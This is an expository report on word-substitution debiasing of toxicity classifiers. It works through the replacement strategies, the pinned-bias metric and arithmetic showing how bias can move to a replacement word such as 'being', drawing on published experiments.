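# Does bias move to the replacement word? Word substitution in text classifiers and how to test for a shift

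## How text classifiers come to penalise harmless words

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic, hateful or abusive a text is. Websites use such programs to moderate comments. Developers build them by machine learning. A training algorithm works through thousands of texts that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic, and adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. The resulting classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences merely because they contain a word such as "muslim", "gay" or "woman". In this report, "lexical debiasing" refers to methods intended to break such links between particular words and the toxic label.

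In one of these methods, the developer replaces every occurrence of "muslim" in the training texts with a more general word, such as "being", and then trains the classifier on the edited texts. The classifier has no labelled example from which to link "muslim" to toxicity. But the abusive comments about Muslims are still in the training data, still labelled "toxic", and now contain "being", so the classifier may learn to penalise that word instead.

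In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) conjectured that bias moves to the replacement word, and their small experiment gave this some support. They called the effect "bias shift" and also "knowledge drift", presumably because the replacement words come from a knowledge base. The second name can mislead, because the effect is unrelated to language changing over time, as when a community reclaims a slur, which the survey discusses separately. Three questions remain: whether the association with toxicity really moves to the replacement word, why a test on the original words might miss the move, and what test would show it. All three depend on how the classifier learned the association.

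### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a much-cited early classifier with the usual set-up. The team, at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion. The team then trained a neural network on these labels to give any new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

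To turn a score into a decision, whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats every text that scores above it as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. A non-toxic text that the classifier flags is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags. If 40 out of 1,000 harmless comments score above the threshold, the rate is 4%. One can also work out the rate for harmless comments that contain a particular word. If it is 4% overall but 60% for comments with "gay", the classifier is much more likely to flag a harmless comment when it contains that word.

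Error rates change with the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic text scores higher than every non-toxic one, and random scores would give 0.5. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, recommend measures of this kind because many classifiers return only scores, and customers set their own thresholds or use the scores to sort comments.

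A classifier can have a high AUC and still penalise harmless words. Dixon and colleagues' baseline classifier had an average AUC of 0.960 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, yet initial classifiers trained on the same data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Few comments contain the word "gay", so errors on those comments barely affect a measure averaged over all comments.

To be useful, a toxicity classifier must associate some words, such as insults, with toxicity. An association is unintended when the word's meaning does not justify it. Dixon and colleagues distinguish this property of the classifier from unfairness, which depends on how the classifier is used. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss anything that requires the word "gay". The same classifier might get comments containing the word published sooner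 on a site that uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator checks first, which would disadvantage everyone else.

### How identity terms pile up in the toxic class

Most posts on a social network are harmless, so a random sample contains little abuse for a classifier to learn from, and researchers tend to search for abuse instead. As Garg and colleagues describe the process, a researcher sends the platform a list of keywords, gets back matching posts, and has annotators label them. If the keywords concern groups that people often attack, the sample includes the names of those groups alongside abuse but misses most of the calm, everyday uses of the same names.

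Such collections can also come from very few people. In a widely used set of tweets compiled by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, according to the survey, two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one person wrote about 99% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on those tweets may be learning the vocabulary of three people. When researchers removed the words most strongly tied to the toxic labels, its performance dropped considerably, which suggests it had relied on those words rather than on what the tweets meant.

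Labelling adds errors of its own. The survey cites a study of the same tweets in which amateur annotators were more likely than experts to call a text toxic, and other work in which annotators wrongly marked tweets in African-American English as toxic. But the imbalance does not need careless annotators. People who write abuse really do use these words, and correct labels will record the fact. Dixon and colleagues counted how often identity terms occurred in their Wikipedia comments:

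| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% |

In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If that share holds throughout the data, roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), six times the overall rate. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments, and "bisexual" was rarer in them than elsewhere, so identity terms are not always overrepresented in toxic comments.

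For a word like "gay", though, training can reduce errors on the labelled examples by raising the score of anything that contains the word, because the higher score will be right more often than wrong. The network that Dixon and colleagues used could take context into account, but the data had too few harmless uses of the word for training to force it to. Borkan and colleagues make the general point that, without constraints, a machine-learning system will often pick up the simplest association that predicts the labels.

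Comment length adds to the problem, because toxic comments tend to be short and Dixon and colleagues found their network sensitive to length. "I am gay" is short and contains the word "gay", so it resembles the abuse in the training data more than it resembles a long, harmless discussion. A classifier can therefore confuse a person's statement about themselves with an attack such as "I hate all gays", which Garg and colleagues describe as a common point of failure.

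Commercial systems still have this problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. They found that the services still frequently rely on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and let through too much hate speech in coded language. These failures are related, because a classifier that depends on telltale words will also miss hatred that avoids them. One of the five services, Jigsaw's Perspective API, has been a standard tool for academic research on toxicity. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun the published tests of it.

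### Identity terms, abusive words and incidental words

Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), who proposed the substitution method in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, call a word a "bias sensitive word" when a classifier is unreasonably biased with respect to it to a very high degree. This report shortens the term to "sensitive word". Their example is a classifier that gives the word "muslims" on its own a 0.81 probability of being hateful. Whether a high score is unreasonable depends on the word, and it helps to distinguish three kinds.

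Identity terms are the best-known harmless words that classifiers penalise. *SS-BERT* (2021), a paper on toxic comments, defines them as words for people with particular demographic characteristics, such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. "Muslim" and "gay" are both identity terms. These words are not abusive in themselves, no matter how often they appear in abuse, and a false alarm affects the people they describe or anyone who wants to talk about them.

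Slurs and plain insults are different, because their association with toxicity is mostly deserved. Badjatiya and colleagues warn against removing obviously hateful words during debiasing and suggest using a dictionary of abusive words to exempt them. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) likewise sets aside every word in a hate speech lexicon before looking for artifacts, meaning features that predict the label without indicating toxicity. Swear words are a less clear case. Swearing is not hate speech, but a classifier in the experiments by Badjatiya and colleagues gave "that's just fucking great, man" a 0.80 probability of being hateful. Still, a swear word, unlike "muslim", gives a classifier some information about the tone of a text.

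Incidental words pick up an association by accident of the sample. In the same experiments, "i gotta go" scored 0.71 and "my house is dirty" scored 0.86, because "gotta" and "dirty" were common in the tweets labelled hateful. One username occurred in 17 training tweets, 13 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the username as a sign of hate. "kat is a woman" scored 0.63 and "alice is a woman" 0.23. In the 2021 paper, a search for artifacts in about 25,000 tweets turned up even "you", "the" and the full stop.

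Incidental words such as "gotta" get less attention than identity terms because an unfair score for them does not single out any group. But they are important to the question of whether "being" could take over the association from "muslim". "Being" names no religion and insults nobody, so if it took over the association, it would be another penalised incidental word, and a developer who checks only a list of identity terms would have no reason to look at it. Incidental words may also need different treatment from identity terms. Using English data from four platforms, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) found in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* that different kinds of spurious artifact need different treatments if a classifier is to be both robust and fair.

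### The main families of lexical debiasing

The most direct remedy is to add harmless texts containing the over-represented words until the balance is right. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 such texts from Wikipedia articles. Badjatiya and colleagues instead replace the sensitive words in the training texts with something more general, which leaves the classifier less information from which to learn a bias. A third approach keeps the wording but changes how much each text counts in training, or drops some texts altogether. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses such weights to imitate a dataset in which identity terms are not associated with abuse. A fourth approach changes the training objective, the quantity to be minimised in training, for instance by adding a penalty on the importance that the classifier gives to identity terms.

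Badjatiya and colleagues preferred replacement because, they argued, suitable extra examples are hard to find and adding them can introduce further bias into the data. Replacement adds no examples, but it puts the replacement term into every text that contained the sensitive word, and each text keeps its old label. By contrast, adding examples, weighting them or changing the objective leaves the wording of the original texts unchanged.

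*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) draws on 83 publications and sorts the remedies a little differently, by what they act on. Text-oriented methods change or create texts, and include word replacement and counterfactuals (copies of a text with, say, "gay" swapped for "straight"). Sample-oriented methods, such as weighting, deal with the distribution of examples and their labels. Model-oriented methods include changes to the training objective. Meta information-oriented methods include tools for explaining a classifier's decisions and the use of outside data, so the Wikipedia articles that Dixon and colleagues added belong in this group. Text- and sample-oriented methods are mostly applied before training starts.

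The overview covers the risk of side effects unevenly. Fillies and colleagues caution that counterfactuals can produce unrealistic sentences and so introduce new sources of bias. They are more confident about replacing words, which they say can effectively combat the unintended links between harmless words and the toxic label. Their description of the method does not mention what associations the replacement might pick up.

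## Replacing sensitive words with more general ones

Badjatiya and colleagues chose to edit the training data and leave the classifier's design alone, partly because a change to the design may suit only one type of classifier. Their method has two stages, finding the sensitive words and replacing them. Written out as a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Choose a set W of sensitive words, using a list made by hand, word counts from the labelled texts, or the scores that an existing classifier gives to single words.
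2. Pick a replacement for each word in W by one of five strategies.
3. Edit the training texts accordingly and train a new classifier on them.

They tried this on two collections. One consists of comments from the Wikipedia discussion pages that Dixon and colleagues had used. The other comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), for which Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon. Crowd workers sorted the tweets into hate speech (5.77%), merely offensive language (77.43%) and neither (16.80%), according to Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020) in *In Data We Trust*. Badjatiya and colleagues merged the first two classes, so about 83% of their tweets counted as hateful. Davidson and colleagues had warned against this merger because it labels many people who merely swear as hate speakers. The merger also complicates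 the Twitter results, because a classifier trained on so many "hateful" tweets will tend to give almost any text a high score.

### Three ways to find the words

The hand-made list contains the roughly fifty identity terms that Dixon and colleagues drew up, including "lesbian", "gay", "sikh", "elderly" and "deaf". Such a list is easy to defend, but it covers only the words its compilers thought of, which would not include a word like "gotta".

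The second way, which the paper calls skewed occurrence across classes, needs only the labelled texts. For each word that occurs often enough and is not plainly abusive, the developer counts how many of the texts containing it are hateful and how many are neutral, then ranks the words by how strongly they skew towards the hateful class. For example, "donkey" would rank high if 30 of the 40 comments containing it were hateful, in a collection where only a tenth of all comments are. On the Wikipedia comments, this rule picked out "donkey", along with "nerd", "mom", "basement" and "get". On the tweets, it picked out "lol", "my", "girl", "gotta" and "yall". Because 83% of the tweets are labelled hateful, a word can occur mostly in hateful texts just by being common in casual speech.

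The third way uses a trained classifier. The developer gives it a text containing only the word w and takes the probability of the hateful label, p(hateful | w), as the word's score. The developer then puts the highest-scoring words into W. This method doesn't require access to the training data, so it also works on other people's classifiers. Badjatiya and colleagues scored 400,000 words with the Perspective API and used the results to construct harmless sentences that it scored wrongly. Their own Wikipedia classifier yielded "pissed", "sexist", "kitten", "wash" and "jew", a mixture of mild swearing, incidental words and an identity term. The Twitter list was nearly all informal spellings: "feelin", "lovin", "tryin", "cryin", "doin".

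### Five replacements for one word

Take the harmless sentence "a muslim moved in next door", and suppose that "muslim" is in W.

The crudest strategy replaces the sensitive word with its part of speech. "A muslim moved in next door" becomes "a NOUN moved in next door", as does the same sentence about a nerd or a donkey. The classifier still receives the information that the word was a noun, but must rely on the rest of the sentence for evidence of abuse.

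Named-entity tags reveal slightly more about the original word. Name-recognition software labels each name with a type, such as PERSON, DATE or ORGANIZATION. The toolkit used in these experiments, spaCy, tags national, religious and political groups as NORP, so the sentence becomes "a NORP moved in next door" if the software recognises the lower-case "muslim". Words that do not name anything in particular, such as "nerd" or "gotta", get no tag and stay in the text.

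The third strategy uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here, 100) so that words with similar uses have similar lists. A program replaces each occurrence of "muslim" with a random choice from the word itself and its nearest neighbours. One text might then read "a hindu moved in next door", another "a christian moved in next door", and a third might not change.

The fourth strategy, which Garg and colleagues later tested for bias shift, replaces the sensitive word with a hypernym, a word for a broader category, as "colour" is for "red". The hypernyms come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with a shared meaning into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader ones. The search can begin at the sensitive word's own set, called WordNet-0, or up to five levels higher, at WordNet-5. As the starting level rises, "muslim" becomes "person", then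 "cause", then "entity". WordNet classes a person as a causal agent and lists "cause" as a synonym for that term, so a sentence can become "A cause moved in next door". WordNet also classes a person as an organism, or "being". Where the search found several general words, Badjatiya and colleagues chose one at random, which may be why Garg and colleagues got "being" for "muslim" at level 3.

The last strategy, centroid embedding, does something similar by averaging word embeddings. It replaces "muslim" with a dummy tag whose embedding is the average for five words, "muslim" and its four closest neighbours with the same part of speech. The sentence becomes "a TAG moved in next door", and the classifier receives an embedding for the tag that lies somewhere in the middle of a cluster of words for religious groups.

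### Which hypernym the search accepts

From its starting level, the search moves up through WordNet's sets, tries every word in each, and stops at the first that already occurs in the training texts. It therefore skips the many general words that nobody uses in a comment. Badjatiya and colleagues explain that a parent word absent from the texts would not help to reduce the bias. Presumably they mean that a new word would only be another name for "muslim", whereas "person" has other uses, many of them harmless. The rule also guarantees that the replacement is a word people actually write, which matters if it picks up an association of its own.

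A word can appear in the training texts and still be an unsuitable replacement, especially when many of those texts are abusive. In the paper's printed examples, the lowest level replaces "queer" with a homophobic slur. Open English Wordnet (2024), a continuation of the original database, shows how this can happen. It still lists the noun "queer" in a set with ten other words, most of them slurs, under the definition "offensive term for a homosexual man". A search that starts at the word's own level tries those synonyms before anything more general, and they are likely to appear in collections of abusive text.

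Replacing "queer" with the slur might unexpectedly make the classifier more lenient towards the slur. The estimate that put 58% of the Wikipedia comments with "gay" in the toxic class puts 48% of those with "queer" there, so about half of the comments with "queer" were harmless. The replacement would therefore put the slur into a few dozen harmless comments.

Other replacements at the lowest level fail in less offensive ways. "Straight" becomes "homosexual", while "homosexual" and "deaf" stay unchanged. Starting at a higher level avoids most of these failures, but a fixed number of levels suits some words better than others because WordNet's branches differ in length. Badjatiya and colleagues note that "Hindu" needs three levels of generalisation and "Muslim" needs two, and suggest that a better scheme would adjust for the difference. Slang is a harder problem, since much of it is not in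 WordNet. The researchers ran a spelling corrector before each search, which may help with a misspelt noun but will not find a broader category for "yall".

### Pinned bias

To measure whether replacement had worked, Badjatiya and colleagues devised pinned bias, or PB. It uses the same single-word scores as the third detection rule. For a set T of words,

PB = (1 / |T|) × Σ |p(hateful | w) − φ|

where |T| is the number of words, the sum runs over every w in T, and φ is a reference value to which the scores are "pinned". PB is therefore the average distance between the scores and φ, and lower is better. Three choices of φ give three versions:

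- **PB-mean** sets φ to the average score of the words in T, so it measures whether the classifier treats them alike.
- **PB-sym** sets φ to 0.5, or to 1/k if there are k classes, and counts deviations in both directions.
- **PB-asym** sets φ to the smaller of 0.5 and the word's own score. A word at 0.7 adds 0.2 to the sum and a word at 0.3 adds nothing, because wrongly calling a word hateful is the more serious error.

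Here are the three versions for three invented words, whose average score is 0.6:

| Word | Score | Distance from the mean | Distance from 0.5 | Excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blick | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| dax | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| wug | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **PB (average)** | | **0.200** | **0.233** | **0.167** |

Suppose another classifier gives all three words 0.9. PB-mean drops to zero, the best possible score, although two of the words score higher than before. PB-sym and PB-asym both rise to 0.4. PB-mean cannot detect a prejudice that applies equally to every word in the set, and its inventors also thought it a poor fit for sets of very different words.

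PB-sym treats 0.5 as the ideal score for a harmless word, although only about one Wikipedia comment in ten is toxic and "kitten" on its own should score far lower. A classifier that gave every harmless word 0.02 would have a very poor PB-sym of 0.48. Similarly, in the experiment with part-of-speech tags and the Wikipedia words picked by the single-word rule, PB-asym fell from 0.0505 to zero, meaning that no word scored above 0.5, while PB-sym rose from 0.2101 to 0.3656. Anyone who saw only the PB-sym result would conclude that the treatment had made things worse. Garg and colleagues make the related objection that one fixed reference value for all words is unrealistic, though they like PB because it is easier to compute than measures that require a balanced set of test sentences for each word.

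PB-asym, which Badjatiya and colleagues mainly relied on, is the most sensible of the three measures, but it is an average, so low scores for most terms can mask high scores for a few. On the Wikipedia data, the untreated classifier had a PB-asym of 0.0144 for the hand-made list, 0.0666 for the list from skewed occurrence and 0.0505 for the list from single-word scores. Badjatiya and colleagues inferred that the classifier was not biased towards the identity terms and that their automatic lists were better. But the figure for the hand-made list is also compatible with serious bias against a couple of groups. If "gay" scored 0.9, "homosexual" scored 0.8 and forty-eight other terms scored below 0.5, PB-asym would be (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 50 = 0.014.

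The figure for the single-word list is also odd because it implies an average score below 0.5 for words that were selected for their high scores. PB-sym counts distances on both sides of 0.5 and PB-asym counts only those above it, so the average score must be 0.5 + 2 × PB-asym − PB-sym, which is 0.39 for this list. Perhaps the selection used one trained classifier and the results came from others, in which case many of the high scores were accidents of a single training run.

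### What the substitution changed

For the main experiments, Badjatiya and colleagues used the same design of convolutional neural network as Dixon and colleagues. This type of network passes small filters along a text to detect informative combinations of neighbouring words. The Wikipedia training set had 95,692 comments and the Twitter training set had 19,881 tweets. Results varied a lot between training runs, so they averaged ten. Logistic regression and other types of classifier gave similar results.

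One test used about 77,000 sentences, half of them hateful, made by inserting identity terms from the hand-made list into templates. It scored classifiers by the summed pinned AUC difference, which is low when a classifier separates toxic from harmless sentences about equally well for every term. For comparison, the team also trained a classifier with 3,465 added harmless texts, following Dixon and colleagues' approach.

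| Treatment | Summed pinned AUC difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.785 | 0.948 |
| Added harmless texts | 1.699 | 0.957 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 1.053 | 0.958 |
| Named-entity tags | 2.893 | 0.945 |
| Random near neighbours | 3.480 | 0.910 |
| WordNet-0 | 2.781 | 0.943 |
| WordNet-2 | 1.634 | 0.958 |
| WordNet-5 | 1.992 | 0.954 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.629 | 0.971 |

Averaged embeddings did best by a wide margin on both measures. Named-entity tags and random neighbours did worse than no treatment. The WordNet results depend heavily on the level. WordNet-0 had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because it leaves some words unchanged and replaces others with close synonyms. Of the WordNet levels, only WordNet-2 beat the added texts, and only slightly. Levels 3 and 4 did worse than level 2, at 2.068 and 2.390, so more general words did not steadily improve the results. A developer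 who picked level 2 because it was the best level on this test would have little reason to expect the same advantage on new data.

The Twitter results for the skewed-occurrence list look contradictory at first. The last column applies the formula for the average score to the published figures:

| Treatment | PB-mean | PB-sym | PB-asym | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0174 | 0.4370 | 0.4370 | 0.94 |
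| WordNet-0 | 0.2238 | 0.3081 | 0.2906 | 0.77 |
| WordNet-5 | 0.0808 | 0.3909 | 0.3873 | 0.88 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.0000 | 0.0204 | 0.0000 | 0.48 |

WordNet-0 made the classifier less prejudiced on average but much less consistent. It cut PB-asym by a third and made PB-mean almost thirteen times as large. Both changes are possible because the untreated classifier gave "lol", "my", "girl" and the other words nearly the same score, around 0.94, so each was far above 0.5 but very close to the group average. WordNet-0 then lowered some of the scores and left others where they were. If seven out of ten words ended up at 0.92 and three at 0.43, PB-asym would be 0.294 and PB-mean 0.206, not far from the published values.

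The words whose scores stayed high were probably those that WordNet does not cover. A search can find a synonym or hypernym for "girl" but is unlikely to find one for "wanna". Badjatiya and colleagues attribute the method's weaker results on Twitter to missing slang and to the tweets' small vocabulary, which often contained no suitable general word. By WordNet-5, the average score had climbed back to 0.88 and PB-mean had shrunk, as would happen if fewer words were replaced at higher levels. Named-entity tags, which do not apply to words like "lol" or "my", left PB-asym slightly higher than before, at 0.4542.

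Averaged embeddings brought both PB-asym and PB-mean down to zero. The PB-mean result is more surprising because it means that every word on the list received the same score. That would be expected if the test words had also been entered as tags. The paper also lists a few hand-written sentences whose scores improved with this treatment. The score for "He is a gay" fell from 0.786 to 0.493, just below the threshold of 0.5, and the score for "are you a nerd ?" fell from 0.928 to 0.294. "Katrina is a female african who is sikh" fell from 0.782 to 0.535 and would still be flagged.

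On the Wikipedia data, there was less bias for the hypernyms to correct. For the hand-made list, WordNet-5 reduced PB-asym from 0.0144 to 0.0057, about the same as adding harmless texts did (0.0058). For the skewed-occurrence list, level 3 worked best and roughly halved PB-asym, from 0.0666 to 0.0326. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed little, with AUC staying within about 0.01 of the untreated classifier's in nearly every case. The main exception was random neighbours on the Wikipedia data, which lowered AUC by about 0.02.

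The random-neighbour strategy performed poorly on the templates, but the argument for it is relevant to all the other strategies. Badjatiya and colleagues explain that replacing all instances of a word with one other word may not decrease the bias, whereas replacing some of them with different variants adds variety and should decrease it. WordNet replacement usually does the former, changing every "muslim" to "person", for example. They argue for it on the grounds that "women" appears more often than "man" in hate speech, although the two words name comparable groups, and a shared general term would remove the difference. That may well even out the treatment of women and men, but how the classifier treats the shared term depends on the other contexts in which it appears in the training texts.

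## How a replacement term can take over the association

When "being" replaces "muslim" in the training texts, how strongly it becomes associated with the toxic label depends on how often people already used "being" and in what kinds of text.

### What the edit does to the counts

Suppose that a sensitive word w occurs in n_w training texts, a share p_w of them toxic, and that the replacement a occurs in n_a other texts with toxic share p_a. After the substitution, all of these texts contain a, and the toxic share among them is

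(n_w p_w + n_a p_a) / (n_w + n_a)

This is the average of the two old shares, weighted by the number of texts, so it always lies between them. If w had the higher toxic share, which is normally why someone wants to replace it, then a's toxic share must rise. How much it rises depends mostly on how common a was.

Take a collection in which 20% of all texts are toxic. The sensitive word occurs in 400 texts, and 280 of them (70%) are toxic. Here is what happens to two possible replacements, both harmless to begin with:

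| Replacement | Texts with it before | Toxic before | Texts with it after | Toxic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 2,000 | 440 (22%) |
| Rare word | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

The common word's rate ends up so close to the overall rate of 20% that a classifier would gain almost nothing by penalising the word, while the rare word's rate is nearly three times the overall rate.

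A replacement may have to be very common to offset the skew of a strongly skewed word. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, about 640 contained "gay". By the earlier estimate, some 370 of those were toxic, compared with about 60 expected at the overall rate of 9.6%. A replacement with a toxic share of 5% would have to occur in roughly 6,700 other comments, or about one in nineteen, to bring the combined share down to 9.6%. "Person" might conceivably be that common, but "disciple" is not. The WordNet search does not check how common a replacement is, because it accepts the first suitable word that occurs at least once in the training texts.

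Several sensitive words often get the same replacement, which strengthens its association with toxicity. When Garg and colleagues tried the method, ten words became "being": "muslim", "prophet", "woman", "christian", "girl", "terrorist", "slave", "man", "child" and "driver". If each of ten words occurred in 400 texts of its own, 70% of them toxic, the toxic share of texts containing the common replacement in the table would be 53% instead of 22%, and the share for the rare one would be 69%. This calculation is pessimistic because real lists include words that appear less often in toxic texts. If five of the ten words had a toxic share of 70% and five had 10%, the share for the common replacement would be 31%.

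Moving further up WordNet merges more words. In Badjatiya and colleagues' examples, "sikh", "queer", "muslim" and "latino" have all become "entity" by the highest level. A more general word is not necessarily more common, and "entity" is rarely used for people. A developer who picks a high level may therefore transfer the contexts of many sensitive words to a term with few harmless uses of its own.

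### The comparison with energy

The idea that bias would shift came from an analogy with physics, in which Garg and colleagues apply to bias the principle that energy cannot be created or destroyed, only transformed. They are partly making a point about society, that prejudice persists, so one round of debiasing will not be enough and developers should keep checking. But when applied to word substitution, the analogy is specific enough to test on the counts.

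The substitution might conserve excess, which is the number of toxic texts containing a word minus the number that the overall rate predicts. In the example, the sensitive word appears in 280 toxic texts and the overall rate predicts 80, so its excess is 200. Before the substitution, the common replacement appears in 160 toxic texts against a predicted 320, an excess of −160, and the rare one appears in 10 against a predicted 20, an excess of −10. After the substitution, the common replacement has an excess of 440 − 400 = 40, and the rare one has an excess of 290 − 100 = 190.

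These are exactly the sums of the old figures: 200 − 160 = 40 and 200 − 10 = 190. They have to be, because substitution adds no texts and changes no labels, so the overall rate stays the same. (If some texts already contained both words, the sum would need a correction for counting them twice.)

So the net excess is conserved, but positive and negative amounts cancel. The harmless uses of the common replacement cancelled four fifths of the excess from the sensitive word. The remaining excess of 40 is also spread over 2,000 texts, so it raises the toxic share by 2 percentage points, whereas the original 190 over 500 texts raised it by 38. Substitution does not conserve the excess per text, which is what leads a classifier to penalise a word.

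Garg and colleagues suggest that their conjecture may also hold for other debiasing methods. However, conservation of the excess does not extend to all of them. Suppose the developer keeps the sensitive word and adds 1,000 harmless texts that contain it, as Dixon and colleagues did on a larger scale. The word's toxic share falls to 280 ÷ 1,400 = 20%. In a large collection the overall rate would hardly change, so nearly all of the excess would disappear, and no other word would have to take it over.

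The analogy holds only in that substitution cannot remove the excess by itself. It moves the whole amount to the replacement word, whose own harmless uses may or may not be enough to cancel it. This is only arithmetic on the training data, and a trained classifier might score "being" quite differently from what the counts suggest.

### When a classifier uses the new correlation

A classifier does not necessarily learn to rely on a correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding unreliable cues in text classifiers, includes a check for whether it has. The check measures how often the classifier predicts the label associated with a cue in texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and compares that with the rate in texts without the cue. For "being", this would mean comparing harmless comments that contain the word with comments that don't. If the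 classifier flags both equally often, or flags those with the word less often, there is no sign that it relies on the word, whatever the counts in the data are.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied what makes a classifier rely on such a cue. They proposed that it depends on how easily the classifier can detect the cue compared with the feature that determines the label, and on how many training examples contain the cue without that feature (counterexamples). In one experiment, they trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers in which the number 2 was a misleading cue. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped relying on the cue once counterexamples made up only 0.1% of the training data. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched,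 the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

Lovering and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before a developer trains them further on labelled examples for a particular task (fine-tuning). Across 20 sets of artificial English sentences, the models needed fewer counterexamples when the true feature was easier to detect relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. They note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

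This is a problem for substitution, because the presence of a single word is about as easy a feature as a classifier can learn, while whether a comment is abusive is a hard one. The counterexamples are the harmless texts that contain the replacement after the edit, 1,560 for the common word in the table and 210 for the rare one. The experimental thresholds do not carry over, though, because no feature of a comment determines its toxicity label as perfectly as the true features determined the labels in those experiments.

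When two cues both fit the labels, their difference in strength can also determine which one the model uses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a language model fine-tuned to distinguish code from prose, with all the code in Spanish and all the prose in English. When given Spanish prose and English code, the model classified them by language.

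### How few examples are enough

A classifier can learn a cue even if it is uncommon in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones, changing a small part of the 24,862 reviews. They then inserted each name into about 10,000 test reviews and examined those with the opposite sentiment to the one paired with the name in training.

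With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 75, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name. The effect was still clear at 0.1%, or about 25 reviews. At that frequency, the wrong name lowered accuracy by 4 points even when only 80% of a name's appearances in training were in reviews of the matching kind.

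Half of those reviews were positive, so a name with 80% of its appearances in one class was 30 points above the overall rate. In the table, the rare replacement is 38 points above the overall rate (58% against 20%), while the common replacement is only 2 points above it. The rare replacement is therefore a plausible cue even in a large collection. The comparison is loose, since judging a film review is a different task and the planted names had no bearing on it. But it suggests that a developer cannot dismiss a replacement term just because it occurs in few texts.

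Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the names changed the prediction. The first layers of the network retrieve information associated with the name. In later layers, a few attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) use this information to shift the output towards one label, in effect before the model has taken the whole review into account. To test this, they copied only the activity along that route from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name, which reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews. Switching off the heads reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6. If fine-tuning created a similar route for "being", the other words in a comment could have little effect on whether the classifier flags it.

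### What a pretrained model already knows

In the counts, w and a are blank symbols, but a pretrained model starts with associations for both. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested how much these associations matter. They fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa on just under 130,000 Wikipedia comments, after removing every comment containing any of 50 identity terms. The pattern of false positives across those terms barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the results with and without the removal. The model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues speculate that it had learnt this from pejorative uses on the web. When they repeated the removal with a network that had no pretraining, the correlation dropped to 0.09. Even in that network, leaving in a small number of comments with a term like "gay"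 brought the old bias back.

*LEVI* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, uses a simplified model in which each feature has its own weight to show mathematically why an old association can survive fine-tuning. If a feature never appears in the fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning cannot change its pretrained weight. Any misleading features in the new data then add to those from pretraining. In a deep network, fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the word, so the old association could weaken, but the RoBERTa result suggests that much of it can remain.

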